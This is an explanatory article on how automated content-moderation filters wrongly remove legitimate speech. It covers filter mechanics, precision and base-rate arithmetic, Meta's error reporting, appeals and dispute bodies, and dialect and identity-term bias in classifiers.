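# Autoimmunity failures: when AI content filters suppress legitimate speech

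## What is an autoimmunity failure, and how does a filter reach its verdict?

An autoimmunity failure occurs when a protective filter wrongly acts against legitimate speech that it exists to protect. The name comes from autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack its own healthy tissue. According to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), an automated security system at Meta, which owns Instagram, suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, an American protest movement, on 17 October 2026, during its demonstrations across the country, and Meta later apologised. The speech at risk includes dialect, satire, reports of wrongdoing, unpopular claims that later prove true, and protest.

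Platforms use automated filters because people post too much for human readers alone to moderate. Content moderation means the rules on what people may post and the means of enforcing them. According to *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (Feerst, 2022), people were posting some 500 million tweets and uploading more than 700,000 hours of video to YouTube each day in 2022. When platforms began relying more on automation early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, urged them to treat the change as temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), the EFF's York and McSherry describe automation as a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech.

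### From upload to verdict

Suppose a bystander films the aftermath of an air strike on a market and uploads the clip with an Arabic caption mourning the dead. Platforms run their checks in different orders, and Kayyali (2025) complains in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that they often refuse to give details. But the main stages are fairly well known.

The simplest check compares the clip with files the platform has already judged. Software computes a hash, a short string of characters, from the video and looks for the same or a very similar string in a database. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built PhotoDNA this way in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse, and in 2016 several large companies announced a shared database for terrorist material. A hash contains no information about who is posting or why. If an armed group has already released the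 same footage as propaganda and the platform has banned it, the filter also removes the bystander's copy.

Near matches are also hard to judge. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image carrying a false headline about public health. A screenshot of that image, with the computer's menu bar showing, should also come down. A third version, in which two small changes of wording make the headline true, should stay up, though all three look much alike to a machine. According to Meta, matching too aggressively will remove millions of acceptable posts, while matching too cautiously will miss the screenshot.

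Keyword rules search the caption for listed words or patterns, regardless of meaning. Kayyali reports that, by Meta's own admission, the most moderated word on its platforms was "shaheed", an Arabic word with several meanings that English speakers usually translate as "martyr". A rule that lists this word will flag posts from mourners as well as recruiters.

Hashes and word lists are of little use against new material, so platforms train classifiers to catch it. Engineers give a statistical model many posts that people have labelled as violating or acceptable, and the model adjusts until it can sort them. It then gives each new post a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the post is to break a particular rule. Reaching a verdict takes another step, and at Meta a separate system chooses whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer.

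That choice depends on the threshold, the score above which a filter acts on an item. One classifier can have several thresholds. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at a lower score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Thresholds can also be combined. In an example from Feerst, the system blocks an image if the model is more than 95 per cent confident that it shows a human nipple and more than 80 per cent confident that there is no baby in the picture. The second condition is an exception for breastfeeding. People choose these numbers, so when a platform lowers a threshold and wrongful removals jump, a person has decided how many of the classifier's errors to tolerate.

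Some checks depend very little on content. Feerst lists signals that can point to a disinformation campaign: how long an account has existed, where its user seems to log in, whether it has links to earlier campaigns, and whether its profile picture appears elsewhere. A behaviour check took down the No Kings account and, according to Meta, nothing the movement had said was at issue. Our bystander, with a week-old account and a burst of uploads from a war zone, might look suspicious too.

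In a newer stage, a large language model is given the post and the written policy and judges whether the post breaks the policy. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using such models for a second opinion on some content before acting. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta was testing more advanced enforcement tools built on them.

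The clip may or may not then reach a human reviewer. Meta's *How technology detects violations* attributes most removals to automated technology, with review teams checking a portion of the rest. Meta ranks the queue so that reviewers see the potentially most harmful material first, and its technology settles some user reports without human review. Reviewers' decisions return to the classifier as training examples, so a reviewer who misreads a caption today can train the classifier to misclassify similar captions later. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that, under current plans, people still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

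Platforms can respond to a post that fails in several ways. Meta groups its measures as "remove, reduce and inform": it can delete the clip, show it to fewer people, or put a label or warning screen over it. A platform can also hide a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere. Repeated violations count as strikes against the account, and the last resort is a permanent ban. The Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised the lack of an intermediate step between the usual strikes and a permanent ban for egregious violations. It suggested that a long but temporary suspension may be more proportionate where there are mitigating factors. The severity of the sanction matters as much as the frequency of error, since a warning screen only reduces the number of people who watch the bystander's clip, while a ban also removes every other clip on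 the account.

### Four outcomes and the terms that describe them

However a filter reaches its decision on a post, there are four possible outcomes. This table uses invented figures for a filter that checks a million posts, 10,000 of which actually break the rules.

| | The filter flags the post | The filter lets the post through |
|---|---|---|
| The post is a violation | True positive: 9,000 | False negative: 1,000 |
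| The post is acceptable | False positive: 9,900 | True negative: 980,100 |

A false positive is an acceptable item that the filter flags as a violation, and a false negative is a violating item that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all items that are violations, here 1 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of all acceptable items that the filter wrongly flags, here 9,900 out of 990,000, which is also 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations, which in the table is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48 per cent.

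This filter correctly passes 99 of every 100 acceptable posts, yet more than half of the posts it flags are acceptable. Acceptable posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so the small share that the filter wrongly flags is larger than the number of violations it catches. Raising the threshold would normally reduce the 9,900 false positives and add to the 1,000 false negatives.

Kayyali warns that a platform may tell a legislator its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. The invented filter scores 98.9 per cent, while a filter that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent.

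### Wrong by which standard?

Filling in the table requires knowing which posts are actually violations. There are at least three standards for judging that, and a flag can be correct under one and wrong under another.

A flag is wrong under the rules when the platform's own policy, properly read, permits the post, so the mistake is the machine's or the reviewer's. Platforms' own statistics usually define false positives and precision in this sense, which works well when people agree about what they are looking at. Feerst's example is telling a dog from a muffin, where a machine's accuracy is easy to define. Feerst argues that if fifty people cannot agree whether a post breaks a hate speech rule, automation only produces the same contested outcomes faster and in greater volume, and that treating a problem of subjectivity as one of accuracy is a mistake. That seems right for the disputed cases,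 but there are many other errors that nearly everyone would recognise once they saw the context.

A flag is legally wrong when the platform withholds a lawful post as illegal. The law and a platform's own rules differ on a large scale. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted more than 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram that broke some country's law but not Meta's own standards, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Very few judgments about whether a post is legal reach a court. Feerst takes the case of a user accused of promoting counterfeit goods. The company investigates, guesses what a judge would say, weighs its own risk and acts, and in most cases nobody learns whether the guess was right. When it was wrong, the fault usually lies with the people who made the legal judgment, even if a machine then applied it to every copy.

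A flag is wrong for the public when the filter correctly applies a policy that forbids the post, but the public is worse off for losing it. The fault is then in the written policy, or in the law if the platform is correctly enforcing a bad one, and a more accurate filter would only remove such posts more reliably. For example, deleting the bystander's clip is a machine's or a reviewer's error if the policy exempts footage documenting abuses. If the policy bans all graphic violence, the deletion is correct, but the public loses evidence of a possible war crime.

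Such losses have occurred, though it is hard to tell which standard each removal failed. Kayyali reports that after Google began using machine learning against terrorist content in 2017, civil society groups saw large amounts of human rights documentation disappear from YouTube and other platforms. A project of the Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, helped restore more than 650,000 items by pressing the platforms directly. The number of items restored suggests that many of the removals were also wrong under the rules.

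An autoimmunity failure can be wrong in any of the three senses, so the term covers more than false positives under the rules. A platform could report excellent precision while its policies kept silencing people they were meant to protect.

### What the immune comparison gets right

Computer scientists compared filters with immune systems before social media existed. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues treated computer security as the problem of telling "self" (legitimate users, sound data) from "other" (intruders, viruses). Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls their work the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

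Their method copies the way the body trains T cells, a type of immune cell. The program cuts the protected file into short strings, generates random strings, and discards any that match a piece of the file, a step called censoring. The remaining random strings become detectors. In their small example, the file contains the pieces 1000, 1001 and 0011 among others, and the random candidates are 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. Censoring discards 1000 and 1001 and keeps 0111 and 0101. If a virus later changes 0011 to 0111, the detector 0111 matches and the alarm goes off, although nobody described the virus to the program.

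An unaltered file can never set off this alarm, because censoring has already removed every detector that would match it. This guarantee holds only if the program has access to all of "self" at the start, and the data are clean then and stay fairly stable afterwards.

Hofmeyr and Forrest gave up that guarantee when they applied the idea to live network traffic in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*. They recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days on a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. No one could list every legitimate connection in advance, so they defined "normal" as whatever occurred frequently in the sample. If a detector matches a rare but harmless connection that doesn't occur during its trial period, the detector will survive and later raise a false alarm. They compare this kind of false positive to an autoimmune response.

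Their remedy also comes from biology. A T cell that binds to a protein needs a second signal, usually a chemical that appears when tissue is damaged, and dies without it. In the artificial version, a human operator provides the second signal. When a detector fires, it alerts the operator, who has a fixed time to confirm the threat. If the operator does nothing, the system treats the alarm as a mistake and replaces the detector to avoid repeating it. By contrast, when a platform automatically removes a high-scoring post and nobody appeals, the post stays down and the classifier does not change. Sending doubtful posts to a reviewer before acting on them is closer to the biological process.

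The comparison fits best where a filter learns what is usual and treats departures as suspect, as many checks on account behaviour do. A harmless item that was rare in the sample looks foreign. Hofmeyr and Forrest had this problem with web servers, which connect to new machines all the time and so have no stable "normal", and had to exclude traffic to them. An account at the centre of a sudden protest presents much the same problem. Classifiers fit the comparison less well because they learn from labelled violations as well as acceptable posts, but they too are likely to do worst on kinds of speech that were scarce in their training data.

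The approach had a mixed engineering record. Twycross, Aickelin and Whitbrook, in *Detecting Anomalous Process Behaviour using Second Generation Artificial Immune Systems*, note that such systems scaled poorly in intrusion detection, and suggest that a naive view of biology may have been the reason. Speech poses a deeper problem because nobody agrees on what belongs to "self". Hofmeyr and Forrest assumed that no string could be both self and nonself, and noted that errors are unavoidable where the two overlap. In speech they overlap constantly, because the same sentence can be a threat from one person and evidence of a threat from another.

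People also adapt to filters, as germs do to the immune system. Hofmeyr and Forrest describe how germs evolve towards gaps in the body's detection. Healthy cells do not disguise themselves to get past the immune system, but an honest speaker whose post was removed may respell a word or blur an image to keep the next one up. This makes the speaker look more like the people the filter is meant to catch.

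## How often are filters wrong, and how would anyone know?

The hypothetical filter in the table above was wrong about more than half of the posts it flagged. Three numbers determine a filter's precision: the base rate, the false positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of violations it catches.

Take a million posts, of which 0.5 per cent break the rules. That makes 5,000 violations and 995,000 acceptable posts. The filter catches 90 per cent of the violations, or 4,500, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or 9,950. It has flagged 14,450 posts in all, so its precision is 4,500 out of 14,450, or about 31 per cent. In general, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

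precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Precision can fall sharply even when the filter stays the same. In this table, the filter always catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable posts, and only the share of posts that are violations varies.

| Base rate | Correct flags per million posts | Wrongful flags per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
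| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |

A developer who tested the same filter on equal numbers of violating and acceptable posts would measure a precision of about 99 per cent. So a precision figure from a laboratory test means little unless violations were roughly as common in the test as they will be in use.

The lower rows of the table are the realistic ones for most kinds of violation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08 per cent. These figures measure what people still saw after filtering, so they indicate only the rough scale of the base rates.

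The same formula can show how low the false positive rate must be to reach a given precision. For 90 per cent precision at a base rate of 0.5 per cent, a filter that makes 4,500 correct flags can make only 500 wrongful ones. That is a false positive rate of about 0.05 per cent (500 out of 995,000), so the filter would have to wrongly flag one-twentieth as many acceptable posts while still catching as many violations. Raising the threshold is the easy way to reduce wrongful flags, but if the filter then caught only half of the violations, it could make no more than about 280 wrongful flags and still reach 90 per cent precision.

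### One set of facts, several denominators

Meta first published its global precision, the share of its removals that were correct, in December 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was an error. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on the two platforms that quarter, and removed less than 0.1 per cent by mistake.

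"Less than one in a thousand" and "about one in ten" describe the same mistaken removals. The first is their share of all posts, most of which no filter would come close to flagging. It is nearly a false positive rate, because almost all posts are acceptable. The second is their share of all removals, which is more useful to someone whose post was just removed and who wonders whether the platform got it wrong.

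Neither shows how many posts the mistakes affected. Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* page lists that count as "false positive volume", alongside removal volume and precision. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the counts for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. That is about 52.7 million wrongful removals in three months, or about 570,000 a day.

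These counts are consistent with the percentages. If at most 10 per cent of Facebook's removals were errors, 36.5 million errors imply at least 365 million removals. The same calculation for Instagram, at 13 per cent, gives about 125 million. Together that is about 490 million removals out of hundreds of billions of posts, or well under 1 per cent. Even if people posted only 200 billion items, the wrongful removals would be about 0.026 per cent of them, so Meta's "less than 0.1 per cent" was cautious.

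At the end of the first half of 2026, Meta reported average precision of around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. The share of Instagram removals that were errors had therefore fallen from as much as 13 per cent to about 8 per cent. Social Media Today had objected to the earlier figures, arguing that a platform that removes far less, as Meta did after its 2025 policy change, will naturally make fewer mistakes. Removing less does reduce the number of mistakes, but it doesn't explain a rise in precision, which would have stayed the same if Meta had cut good and bad removals in proportion. Precision rises when a platform gives up its most doubtful removals, some of which would have been correct. Social Media Today pointed to a 20 per cent drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment as a sign that more abuse was staying up.

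Relative claims are even harder to interpret. Meta told the *Financial Times* that its language models make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). That could mean a fall from 10 errors in every 100 decisions to 8.7, or from 40 to about 35.

Quarterly averages also hide short failures. Meta reported that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", while the rate of mistakes otherwise stayed steady. It did not specify how long the bug lasted. At the previous quarter's rate, doubling the mistakes for one day would have meant another 570,000 acceptable posts removed, but would have added only about 1 per cent to the quarter's count of mistaken removals. Quarterly figures also give a post wrongly removed on the day of a demonstration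 the same weight as one wrongly removed on any other day.

### How Meta arrives at its precision figure

Meta cannot check every removal, so it estimates precision from samples. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label each sampled item as violating or not violating the company's policies, and the estimate is the share they label as violating. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement. Meta gives the result as a range with 95 per cent confidence, for instance 9,800 to 9,900 correct decisions out of every 10,000. The range accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for mistakes in the labels.

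Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company converts this percentage into a count. Meta measures precision separately for each type of harm, applies the result to the number of removals of that type, and adds up the errors. It avoids using overall precision because the types differ so much in size. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement.

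The same imbalance affects how to read the headline figure of 91 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform removes 300 million items as spam with 92 per cent precision, and 10 million for violence and incitement with only 60 per cent precision. Its overall precision is still 91 per cent, even though four in ten removals for violence and incitement, a category in which a good deal of angry political speech is at risk, are wrong. Meta also samples content in multiple languages but gives a single global figure for each platform, which can hide errors in a particular language. A language that accounted for 1 per cent of removals could have a precision of 50 per cent and lower the global figure by less than half a percentage point.

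Meta acknowledges that its labellers make mistakes, but says these typically do not affect the measurement. If the mistakes were random, they would make measured precision lower than true precision, because there are many more correct removals than wrong ones to mislabel. With a true precision of 91 per cent and a random labelling error of 5 per cent, the measured precision would be about 87 per cent.

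Mistakes that labellers share with the filter are more worrying. If a classifier trained on reviewers' decisions misreads a mourner's use of "shaheed" and removes the post, a labeller may well misread it the same way and record the wrongful removal as correct. A second labeller with the same training would probably agree. Measured precision would then be too high, and a larger sample would not correct it.

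Some evidence suggests that labelling can substantially change such figures. In the last quarter of 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributed this to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples. The company has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If it did the same for precision, similar models could be used both to remove posts and to assess whether the removals were correct.

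Even with perfect labels, Meta's precision measure would count removing a valuable post under a bad rule as a success. The measure also covers only removals, so it excludes posts that Meta leaves up but shows to fewer people. On some platforms, a measure limited to removals would miss much of the moderation. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati (2026), compared the reports that eight social media platforms filed for the EU in the second half of 2025. Removing content made up 89 per cent of YouTube's decisions, but TikTok and Pinterest most often restricted a post's visibility, and Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X typically suspended users. Meta says the measure covers the majority of its enforcement actions, but defines it in terms of pieces of content and does not explain how a wrongly suspended account would affect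 the figure.

Samples of posts also miss what people decide not to write. If a filter wrongly removes two of a user's posts about a war, the user may not write a third. The filter's measured error rate may even fall as a result, because people post less of the speech it misjudges.

Finally, Meta counts errors by its automated systems and its human reviewers together, so the 52.7 million wrongful removals cannot be divided between machines and people. Outsiders also cannot tell how many involved protest, satire or evidence of abuses rather than, for example, advertisements mistaken for spam.

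### What appeals can and cannot measure

Another way to look for errors is to count how often platforms reverse their decisions. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, about 0.7 per cent of uploads, and reinstated 8.95 million (4.4 per cent of removals) after further review, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The figure is much higher for appealed decisions in the EU, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to challenge moderation. Platforms there reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

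The two figures come from different sets of decisions, but much of the gap could arise because one is a share of appeals and the other a share of removals. Imagine a platform that removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 60 of the 100 wrong removals and 90 of the 900 correct ones. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, it reverses 60 of 150 appealed decisions, or 40 per cent, and restores 60 of 1,000 removed posts, or 6 per cent. The true error rate is 10 per cent. If users had appealed only ten of the wrong removals and the same 90 correct ones, the reversal rate would have been 10 per cent and the restoration rate 1 per cent, although the filter's error rate would not have changed.

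The number of posts restored on appeal is best read as a rough minimum for the number wrongly removed, since it misses wronged users who gave up, never noticed the removal or did not know how to appeal. The minimum is only rough because a platform may sometimes restore a post in a doubtful case, even if removing it was not a mistake. Platforms may also uphold wrongful removals, especially if the reviewer on appeal misreads the post in the same way as the first reviewer.

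Appeals mostly test decisions against the platforms' own rules. According to the European Commission, 99 per cent of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than removed content reported as illegal. A high reversal rate is therefore evidence that platforms misapply their rules, but it shows little about how often they misjudge the law and nothing about whether the rules are good.

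### Disputes before outside bodies

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent, certified body outside the courts, whose decisions do not bind the platform. In the year to March 2026, platforms lost about 88 per cent of the more than 10,200 decisions in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). But 72 per cent of all the decisions were defaults, in which the centre found for the user without seeing the content because the platform had not supplied it. A default is evidence that the platform failed to cooperate, but it does not show whether the original decision was wrong.

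Where the centre did review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. That figure combines two kinds of error, because people can complain about posts left up as well as posts removed. For removals alone, the centre overturned 52 per cent of the nearly 600 decisions it reviewed (55 per cent on Facebook, 49 per cent on TikTok and 47 per cent on Instagram). For posts left up, the rate was 63 per cent. By this measure, platforms were wrong at least as often when they left posts up as when they removed them, although the two groups of complainants are too different for a strict comparison.

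One of the pictures Facebook removed was a nude by a Czech photographer who had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules required. The photographer complained in December 2025, the centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The removal was wrong under the rules, but it is unclear from the published account whether a machine or a reviewer was responsible.

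Default decisions distort the results of other bodies too. User Rights, based in Berlin, found 84.4 per cent of platform decisions unjustified in its concluded proceedings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, reports a figure of 72.1 per cent for the cases where the body examined the substance. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, User Rights decided 66 per cent on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the complainant.

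Disputes reach these bodies selectively, so their results do not show that half or more of all removals are wrong. Complainants have to know that the bodies exist, believe that they have a case and fill in a form, which Appeals Centre Europe offers in seven languages. Organisations also file in bulk. About half of the reviewed disputes over posts left up came from three civil society groups, and Appeals Centre Europe sided with them in 68 per cent of those. Platforms may bias the results further by choosing which content to hand over. This matters most for suspended accounts, where the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but enough material to decide fewer than 150. It overturned about a third of those, and nobody can tell whether the rest were similar.

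An overturn rate of 52 per cent among contested removals is thus compatible with an error rate of 9 per cent among all removals. The disputes are still informative, because they are the only measure here in which someone other than the platform reviews individual posts.

Winning a dispute does not necessarily bring a post back, either. The European Commission overstates the effect of the outside bodies' decisions when it describes them as restoring content and accounts. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90 per cent of decided cases, compared with around 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. Counting only restored posts would therefore miss most of the errors that User Rights identified at Meta.

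### Official accuracy rates and audits

The European Commission explains that the DSA also requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, which in principle fills some of the gaps in Meta's global figure. Since the second half of 2025, the largest platforms have used a standard template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate) for each service and language. But the companies still measure these themselves, and a high accuracy rate can hide poor precision for the reasons already given.

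A common template has not made the reports comparable. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found unclear data, missing explanations and many decisions in an unspecified "other" category (91 per cent at Snapchat, 70 per cent at Facebook and 49 per cent at Instagram). When Snapchat changed its reporting to fit the template, the number of user reports it listed under sexual exploitation and abuse of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100. Someone who saw only the two totals might have concluded that the problem had almost vanished.

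Whether an audit could settle such doubts depends on what the auditor checks. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. In an opinion published with Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY concluded that the company had suitable internal controls and had calculated its metrics fairly according to its stated criteria. It also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques "can result in materially different measurements". An audit of this kind guards against a company making up its numbers or adding them up wrongly, but the auditors do not judge afresh whether removed posts broke the rules. This audit also took place almost four years before Meta published a global precision figure.

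A more useful audit would let outsiders draw a random sample of removed posts and label them with the context in view. This would avoid the main weakness of appeals, which miss people who never complain. An auditor needs about 3,500 posts to measure an error rate of about 10 per cent to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. Doing this separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 83,000 posts, a manageable number compared with the several hundred million removals a quarter on Facebook and Instagram. Finding qualified labellers might be harder. According to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, the two platforms together report 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish and one who speaks Maltese.

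## Why do filters misread dialect, reclaimed slurs and some languages?

Labellers influence a classifier most when engineers train it on their judgments, long before any audit. If they don't know a dialect, they can label its ordinary words as rude in the training data. Most of the research concerns African American English, a variety of English spoken by many but not all African Americans, and by some other people.

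### How a dialect comes to look like abuse

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a filter for online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored the first sentence 95 per cent for toxicity and the second 6 per cent. A gap like this can build up in three stages: collecting posts, labelling them and training the classifier.

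Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so researchers usually collect examples by searching for suspicious words. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) describe how this affected a collection that two of them helped create. The search used a crowdsourced list of hate terms, some of which are common in African American English, so the collection contained a disproportionate amount of that dialect. Another collection took most of its sexist examples from arguments about an Australian television show. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), one author wrote 70 per cent of that collection's sexist tweets and one wrote 90 per cent of its racist tweets.

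The people who then label the posts are often paid workers who don't know who wrote a tweet, to whom, or in what conversation. A worker unfamiliar with the dialect sees a swear word in "I saw his ass yesterday" and may well mark the tweet as offensive.

In training, the classifier learns whatever predicts the labels. The data don't show which part of a tweet the worker objected to. If most tweets containing "ass" are labeled "offensive", the classifier gives the word more weight and then gives high scores to harmless tweets that contain it. Even a model that can use context may rely on the word alone, because it learns to distinguish offensive from harmless uses only if the training data include enough harmless ones.

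### Identity terms as shortcuts

Training can go wrong even when every label is correct. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia pages where editors discuss articles. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments.

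In a test sample from the same source, 9.6 per cent of the comments were toxic. At that rate, 100,000 comments would include 9,600 toxic ones. About 500 of the 100,000 would contain "gay", and about 288 of those, or 58 per cent, would be toxic. The same calculation for "heterosexual" gives about 6 per cent. These are rough estimates because the published percentages are rounded, but a classifier that treated "gay" as a sign of a toxic comment could be right more often than not in this collection.

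Dixon's team tested the classifier by inserting 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am a ..." and "I hate all ...", producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then retrained it with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, chosen to balance the most affected terms. The total gap between the terms' false positive rates and the overall rate fell by 29 per cent. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused much of the error. People had used "gay" as an insult, and the labellers may have judged those comments correctly, but the classifier wrongly treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity. In a similar example from Jigsaw, a naively trained model gave a toxicity score of 0.82 to an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day.

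### When the labels are wrong too

Sap and colleagues suspected that labellers were also making mistakes. They used a statistical tool to estimate the dialect of each tweet from its words, in two collections of labelled tweets totalling about 125,000. In both collections, tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to carry a label such as "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35).

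They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly called 46.3 per cent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English, meaning English with words more typical of white users. Yet its accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5 per cent, so accuracy alone would suggest that it worked better for speakers of the dialect. Its accuracy could be higher because the labellers had marked so many of the African American English tweets as offensive. The classifier was wrong about only 5.7 per cent of these tweets overall but at least 46.3 per cent of the non-offensive ones, so no more than about 12 per cent can have been labelled non-offensive.

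All these figures depend on the labels being correct. Like Meta's precision estimates, they exclude any mistakes the labellers share with the classifier, so the real false positive rate could be even higher.

An experiment with 1,351 tweets tested whether the labels depended on missing context. Separate groups of workers rated the same tweets, each group giving five ratings per tweet. Workers given no information about dialect said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of their ratings of African American English tweets. The figure was 33.1 per cent among workers shown the likely dialect and 30.1 per cent among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Because the tweets were the same, the difference must have come from what the workers knew. The experiment doesn't show which ratings were right. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues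 acknowledge, and three-quarters described themselves as white.

Annotators' labels also vary with their own beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study, also led by Sap, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to flag harmless African American English and to miss anti-Black abuse, and both errors would harm Black users.

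Davidson and colleagues checked whether the problem was confined to a few datasets. They trained simple word-counting classifiers on five datasets and applied them to tweets from people who mostly used black-aligned or white-aligned language. One classifier flagged 17 per cent of the black-aligned tweets as offensive, against 6.5 per cent of the white-aligned ones. Another flagged 18 per cent and 8 per cent as abusive. Almost every comparison showed a higher rate for black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often, so more expert labellers had not solved the problem.

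Nobody knew how many of the tweets were really abusive, which is a weakness of this design. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed it by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets containing the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which African Americans often use harmlessly, one classifier called 42 per cent of the black-aligned tweets offensive and 35 per cent of the white-aligned ones. But it was less likely to call the black-aligned tweets hate speech (58 per cent against 65 per cent). Differences in vocabulary therefore explain a good deal of the original gap, though probably not all of it.

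Newer language models are also trained on very little text in the dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training collections, partly because the filters developers use to clean the data remove it disproportionately. A filter's errors can therefore limit what later models learn.

### Audits of commercial filters

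The early studies mostly tested classifiers that researchers had trained themselves. Hartmann and colleagues tested five filters that companies offer to other websites, with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. This table gives their results for two English datasets, one of longer online comments and one of short social media posts.

| Service | Acceptable comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed | Acceptable short posts wrongly flagged |
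|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% |

These rates do not predict how often the filters err on ordinary posts, because researchers compile such datasets from unusually difficult material. But the choice of filter matters. A website that used Google's service on the longer comments would wrongly flag about 18 times as many acceptable ones as a website that used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues also suspect that customers, who set their own thresholds, cause some of the errors by choosing poor settings.

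Some groups fared much worse than the averages. Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 partly machine-written sentences about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were harmful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether identity terms themselves were responsible by changing only those words in each sentence. Replacing a word for a dominant group with "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect varied, and words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than words for white people. Still, this test gives stronger evidence that filters react to the words themselves than a comparison of different posts, which may differ in other ways.

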